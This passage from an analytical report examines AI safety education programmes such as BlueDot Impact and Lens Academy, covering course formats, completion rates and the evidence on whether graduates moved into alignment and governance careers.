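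To fit everything in, they skimmed each text in a fifth of the suggested time and then discussed it for about twice that long. For example, they spent five minutes skimming a 25-minute reading and 11 minutes discussing it. The organisers had planned to continue until 6pm, but everyone was exhausted by about 3pm.

All five people who stayed to the end said they got what they wanted, but they already knew the basic arguments, and nobody tested what they remembered later. The organisers worried that people would forget material they had crammed. They thought the format suited students who were reluctant to commit to weeks of meetings, as long as someone experienced was there to correct misunderstandings.

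Lens Academy, another provider of free online courses, kept the weekly schedule but replaced most of the reading list. Its six-week introductory course in 2026 uses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. Lens Academy believes most introductions touch on many topics without getting people to understand why alignment is hard.

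A participant described the course in *Reflections on Lens Academy*. After each chapter, people wrote down everything they could remember without looking back, noted what confused them or what they doubted, and then answered questions about the argument. An AI tutor answered questions and commented on their written answers. Each person had a partner who checked every week that they had done the reading, and there was a weekly group discussion.

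The participant had expected a single book to be restrictive but found it made the discussions more coherent. The course follows Bernardi's advice on practice and feedback closely, and its AI tutor is a cheap substitute for some of the expert feedback he wanted. But a single book gives newcomers only one view of the field. Lens's founder commented that its other courses use dozens of separate resources, and that the introductory course would probably add material on the wider field and on next steps. Lens also departs from Bernardi on admissions by accepting everyone who signs up.

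### BlueDot's courses in 2026

BlueDot Impact redesigned its courses in 2025 after more than 50 interviews with experts, a much larger version of what Bernardi had recommended to the commenter. It concluded that its existing courses were not comprehensive enough and planned separate ones for policymakers, machine learning engineers and other groups. Its three main AI courses in late 2026 are *AGI Strategy*, *Technical AI Safety* and *Frontier AI Governance*.

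| Course | Total time | Preparation per unit | Discussion per unit | Expected background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours, 5 units | 3 hours | 2 hours | No particular field; some prior reading and thinking about AI |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours, 6 units | 2–3 hours | 2 hours | Basics of how language models learn |
| Frontier AI Governance | About 40 hours, 6 units | 4–5 hours | 2 hours | No technical qualification; some familiarity with AI helps |

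Participants can take one unit a week or one a day. The intensive format is therefore now a standard option, though it allows far more time for reading than the 2022 weekend did. The basic method is still the one Bernardi used. BlueDot Impact's recent job advert, *Facilitator*, offers $250 per session and rules out people who prefer lecturing.

The AGI Strategy and technical courses put about eight participants in each group. For 500 people, that means 63 groups, compared with 84 if each group had six, so BlueDot needs a quarter fewer facilitators. Each person gets the same 15 minutes in a two-hour call with eight people as in a 90-minute call with six. BlueDot says it will try to match applicants to a group that fits their schedule, and does not mention matching them by background.

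The project is no longer part of the technical course. People can apply afterwards for a separate 30-hour Project Sprint with weekly mentoring from an AI safety expert, which should provide the feedback that earlier participants lacked. BlueDot still does not list agent foundations as a topic.

The technical course closely follows Bernardi's advice on entry requirements. It lists what applicants should know and directs those who don't know it to a two-hour introduction. AGI Strategy follows his rule about choosing one audience less closely. It is for experienced professionals, people about to start safety jobs and ambitious newcomers, and BlueDot Impact encourages anyone unsure whether they fit to apply. BlueDot Impact still rejects some applicants, but says it cares less about applicants' CVs than about what they will do next.

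## Did the courses move people into alignment and governance work?

Many people who took the courses now work on AI safety. It is much harder to tell how many of them would have done so without the courses, and Bernardi doubted that anyone would ever find out.

### Who a short course can help

Bernardi warned that a short course can't give people skills they lack, whether in machine learning or international relations. Such a course could do more for people who already had the skills. He suggested using the end of the course to encourage or support everyone else in filling the gaps they had found.

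BlueDot's data partly supports this. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and high schoolers 4.5, even though BlueDot had picked the high schoolers for their commitment. PhD students were the most likely to submit a high-quality project, at 27%, while postdocs and professors were the least likely, at 6%, so expertise alone did not predict good projects. Some of the busiest participants told BlueDot they saw no need for a project because their jobs already involved similar work.

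Bernardi also wanted courses to connect people to whatever came next. BlueDot Impact wrote in its report on 2023 that it encouraged students to plan their next steps at the end of each course and suggested promising graduates to recruiters at partner organisations. The show notes for Bernardi's September 2023 interview with Pour (2023) link to the AISF courses, BlueDot's list of opportunities, the 80,000 Hours job board and the Horizon Fellowship, which offers policy training. These links are more useful to someone who is nearly ready to apply for a job than to someone who first needs to spend a year learning machine learning.

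The next steps were less clear in governance. Bernardi acknowledged on the Effective Altruism Forum that BlueDot was still working out the pipeline, and promised to publish careers information as the team established it. In the meantime, he recommended advice written mostly for people in the United States. In another comment, he asked the author of a policy guide whether everything in it required US citizenship, and what hidden barriers a foreigner might face. The shortage of advice for people outside the United States was a significant gap, because BlueDot was based in Britain and had participants from around the world.

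Training policymakers avoids the problem because they already have the relevant jobs. Bernardi wrote in 2023 that BlueDot was educating British policymakers, but BlueDot's report on that year mentions only training materials. Neither source says how many officials were trained or gives an example of what they did differently afterwards. Bernardi later wrote that the course had helped bring policymakers up to speed, which may be true, but there is no published evidence to check it against.

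### What Bernardi thought organisers could measure

Bernardi wrote that there were few concrete measures of a course's value. Like schools and universities, BlueDot pointed to what its graduates did next. But the effects often come long after the course, and people apply because they are already interested in the subject. He concluded that organisers would "never know the counterfactual", meaning which steps people took because of the course.

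Bernardi thought narrower aims were easier to test. BlueDot could count how many people finished a project that would help them towards a career in AI safety, and any organiser can use tests or coursework to check what people have learned. Otherwise he relied on impressions, such as people regularly telling the team that the course had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organisations.

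Bernardi was right that nobody can know what a particular graduate would have done without the course. But "never" is too pessimistic about the average effect, which organisers can estimate by comparing people who took the course with similar people who did not.

### How many people finished

In his 2024 essay, Bernardi put the completion rate at about 75% in one place and closer to 80% in another, and compared this with about 20% for large open online courses. When a commenter asked what counted as completion, he said he had meant attending all eight discussions in the taught part of the course, and that he had given the 75% from memory without checking it.

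| Round | Attendance | Participants who submitted a project |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | 71% attended at least three quarters of discussions | no figure |
| Early 2022 | only patchy reports from facilitators | no figure |
| February 2023 | not tracked | 17% |
| March 2024 | 71% attended session 8 | 36% |
| June 2024 | 67% attended session 8 | 50% |

By Bernardi's definition, completion in March 2024 cannot have been higher than 71%, since nobody who missed session 8 attended all eight. It was probably much lower. Jones found that only about 30% of participants missed at most one session, but this strict measure counts a session as missed even if the participant made it up with another cohort, and it seems to include the project phase. The average drop-out rate was 17%, so about 83% did not drop out. Bernardi may have been remembering a looser measure like this one.

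For much of the time he ran the courses, the team also had no reliable attendance records, so his averages can't rest on much data from those rounds. The comparison with open online courses also favours BlueDot, because anyone can enrol in those with a few clicks, while BlueDot selected its participants and put them in small groups that expected them to turn up.

Bernardi suggested completed projects as the measure, and the early results were poor. In February 2023, only 17% of participants submitted a project, in a project phase that BlueDot later described as unstructured and unhelpful. By June 2024, half did. Jones thought the improvement might have come from keeping cohorts together, setting weekly goals and providing templates and examples of good projects. The share of all participants who submitted a high-quality project rose from 15% in March to 28% in June, but June was the first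 round in which BlueDot formally hired people to judge the projects, so part of this increase could be due to different marking.

### What people said after the 2021 course

In a survey at the end of the summer 2021 round, participants estimated how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course. The average rose from 57.5% to 68%. The comparison depends on people remembering their earlier plans accurately, and only about half the participants answered the survey. Among respondents, 42% had become more concerned about the risks from AI, 5% had become less concerned, and 49% had not changed their minds.

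Facilitators were more cautious. On average, they thought 1.5 people in each cohort were at least 80% likely to go into AI safety. Across all 33 cohorts, that would be about 50 people, or 30% of the participants. This is a rough estimate because only 15 of the 28 facilitators responded.

One participant had spent five years considering a career in AI safety and decided after the course that it wasn't the right one, at least for the time being. This was useful to the participant, and probably to the field, but it would count as a failure if the course were judged only by how many participants took jobs in the field.

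### Careers after the 2022 alignment course

The best evidence on careers is a May 2024 study that Erwan wrote for BlueDot Impact about the alignment course he and Bernardi ran in early 2022. The course received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Bernardi reported a higher figure of 520 participants for the same period, perhaps because he included the governance track. If so, the study leaves out many people who were considering policy careers.

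Erwan used application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles to estimate that 18 of the 342, or 5%, were working on AI safety when they were accepted. To find out what they were doing two years later, he searched for their profiles, websites and blog posts, and sent them a survey in January 2024. He concluded that 123 were then working on AI safety roughly full-time. He published this as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. The share could be higher among people who took the course, since some of the 342 may never have started it.

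That leaves 105 people who entered the field after receiving an offer. Of these, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, and had tentative plans for doing so. Erwan believed the course had helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. Erwan wrote in the body of the post that most of the 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course, but in the conclusion made the same claim about all 20.

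The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 for 342 people. This gives very different prices depending on whom one counts:

- **Everyone who entered the field.** The cost is about £1,430 for each of the 105.
- **People with no earlier plan to enter.** The cost is about £7,500 for each of the 20. If "most of the 20" means only 11 people, it rises to about £13,700.

Even the highest of these costs is low for a full-time worker in a small field. But many people take several programmes before they get a job. Ryan Kidd, for example, took the MATS pilot and an AISF course. If both programmes count him as a success, each one's cost per person will look lower than the total cost of training him.

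### How many would have entered anyway?

Erwan had no comparison group, so the £1,430 figure only describes the course's effect if none of the 105 people would have entered the field without it. That is very unlikely, since 85 of them already wanted to. Nobody knows how many of the 324 people who were not yet working on AI safety would have entered the field anyway. If 20% would have, that is 65 people, which leaves 40 who entered because of the course, at a cost of about £3,760 each.

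A before-and-after count can't separate the course's effect from the effects of ChatGPT and a growing job market. ChatGPT came out after the course and before Erwan counted the jobs, by which time there were more of them to apply for. Erwan's case for the 20 rests partly on the career plans they described in January 2022, but people with no firm plans were the ones ChatGPT might have persuaded. The growth of the field may also have made the course more useful, because its graduates were well placed to apply for the new jobs.

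In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, MATS and AI Safety Camp, and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, quoted Bernardi's remark about the counterfactual and proposed a way around the problem.

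Many programmes score applicants and accept those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so if those who got in are much more likely to be working on AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably caused the difference. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. They could do it with old application scores and public career profiles, though they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data. Most programmes are too small to get a clear answer alone, so Thomas-Walters suggested combining their data.

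BlueDot would be a good candidate for a study comparing participants with rejected applicants. It turned down 108 people for the 2022 course, and far more since. Its application scores are also weak predictors of how people will do on the course. In March 2024, 14% of the applicants it rated most highly submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others it accepted. That is a problem for admissions, but it makes rejected applicants a fairer comparison. When Jones looked up a few of them, some were already working on AI safety or seriously trying to, which shows that at least some people pursue this work without the course.

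Commenters reasonably objected that comparing borderline applicants could miss most of a programme's value if a few exceptional people produce most of its benefit. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Kidd argued that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field faster, and that there may be too little time before AGI to use a cohort for a randomised trial. But comparing borderline applicants doesn't require a randomised trial, and it could also measure how quickly people enter the field.

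### Where graduates are now

BlueDot Impact says on its website that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. Thomas-Walters criticised this figure because BlueDot does not explain what an impactful role is, how many people it counted or how it counted them. BlueDot also says its alumni include people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

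A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 or more alumni would be at least 2,500 people. In an October 2026 interview listed by BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. Unless almost the entire field found its jobs within six months of a BlueDot course, the 25% must mean something narrower or looser than it seems to. BlueDot may count only recent graduates, include people who already had a suitable job, or define impact broadly enough to include biosecurity.

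BlueDot's totals for past years are also inconsistent. BlueDot wrote in its report on 2023 that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, but the yearly numbers on its website add up to 1,300 for 2022 and 2023.

Future placement rates could improve even if the teaching stays the same, because more selective courses usually have more successful graduates. BlueDot offered places to 76% of applicants in early 2022, but by March 2025 it accepted 28% to its alignment course.

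### Does the field need more newcomers?

By 2026 the debate had shifted from whether courses like BlueDot's were effective to whether the field still needed what they produced. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who made the case for field-building that year began by arguing that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety may achieve more than they would by spending the same time on their own research. This argument only works if people's careers are easy enough to influence.

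In 2023, the grantmaker's team surveyed a few hundred people who were doing valuable work on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups came up most often, at 25%. The grantmaker concluded that many people now joining research and policy organisations would do more good by starting or building up programmes like these.

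The survey is good evidence that such programmes feature in successful careers, but it can't show how often the programmes work because it left out people who attended the same groups and then did something else.

One reply was that it may be too late to start with beginners. The commenter who expected half of all newcomers to fall permanently behind AI systems in research ability also forecast that AI would outperform top human experts by 2028. Erwan measured the careers of the 2022 participants two years after their course, and someone who starts a course in December 2026 won't reach that point until the end of 2028. If that forecast is right, it makes more sense to help people who are already close to a job.

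The grantmaker thought short timelines were a serious problem mainly for work with high school students, and the commenter accepted that the objection was much weaker for policy and communications. Short timelines are therefore a stronger argument against recruiting new alignment researchers than against teaching governance, although there is less evidence that the governance courses lead to jobs.

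A different complaint is that the field has plenty of beginners and too few people to train them. Thomas-Walters cited a review by Weronika Żurek, who found shortages of senior mentors, experienced operations staff and grantmakers. Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships in 2026, about as many as now work in the field. Kidd said that strong mentors were much rarer than strong applicants to MATS, and that the mentors were volunteers who wanted to work only with the best applicants.

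Employers' experience partly supports this. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring, reports that one job attracted 670 applications. One employer routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the next stage. But it also describes jobs that stayed open for months, and a candidate who went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. Most of the job seekers interviewed had responded to an earlier article by the same researchers, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented.

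Some of the employers' screening questions tested whether candidates had attended AI safety events and programmes and knew the community's vocabulary. An introductory course provides both, so it could help a graduate get a job ahead of an equally capable outsider without adding anyone to the field. Thomas-Walters made a similar point about all placement figures, which is that a new hire only counts as growth if nobody equally good would otherwise have taken the job.

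Several commenters thought this was too narrow a way to judge programmes. Courses can save employers time by identifying good candidates, which Thomas-Walters accepted as a benefit. They can also bring together people who start new organisations and so create jobs. Kidd quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Another commenter expected people at Anthropic to donate so much that the field would be short of good people and projects to fund.

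BlueDot still believes the main shortage is of people. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* put the number working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000 and said the field needs 100,000 by 2030. Courses alone could not produce a fiftyfold increase, because the graduates would need someone to train and employ them. BlueDot now also offers in-person programmes, and grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for changing careers or starting new projects. This is much closer to the support with next steps that Bernardi wanted, but it costs far more. The smallest career grant would have paid for more than 30 places on the 2022 course.
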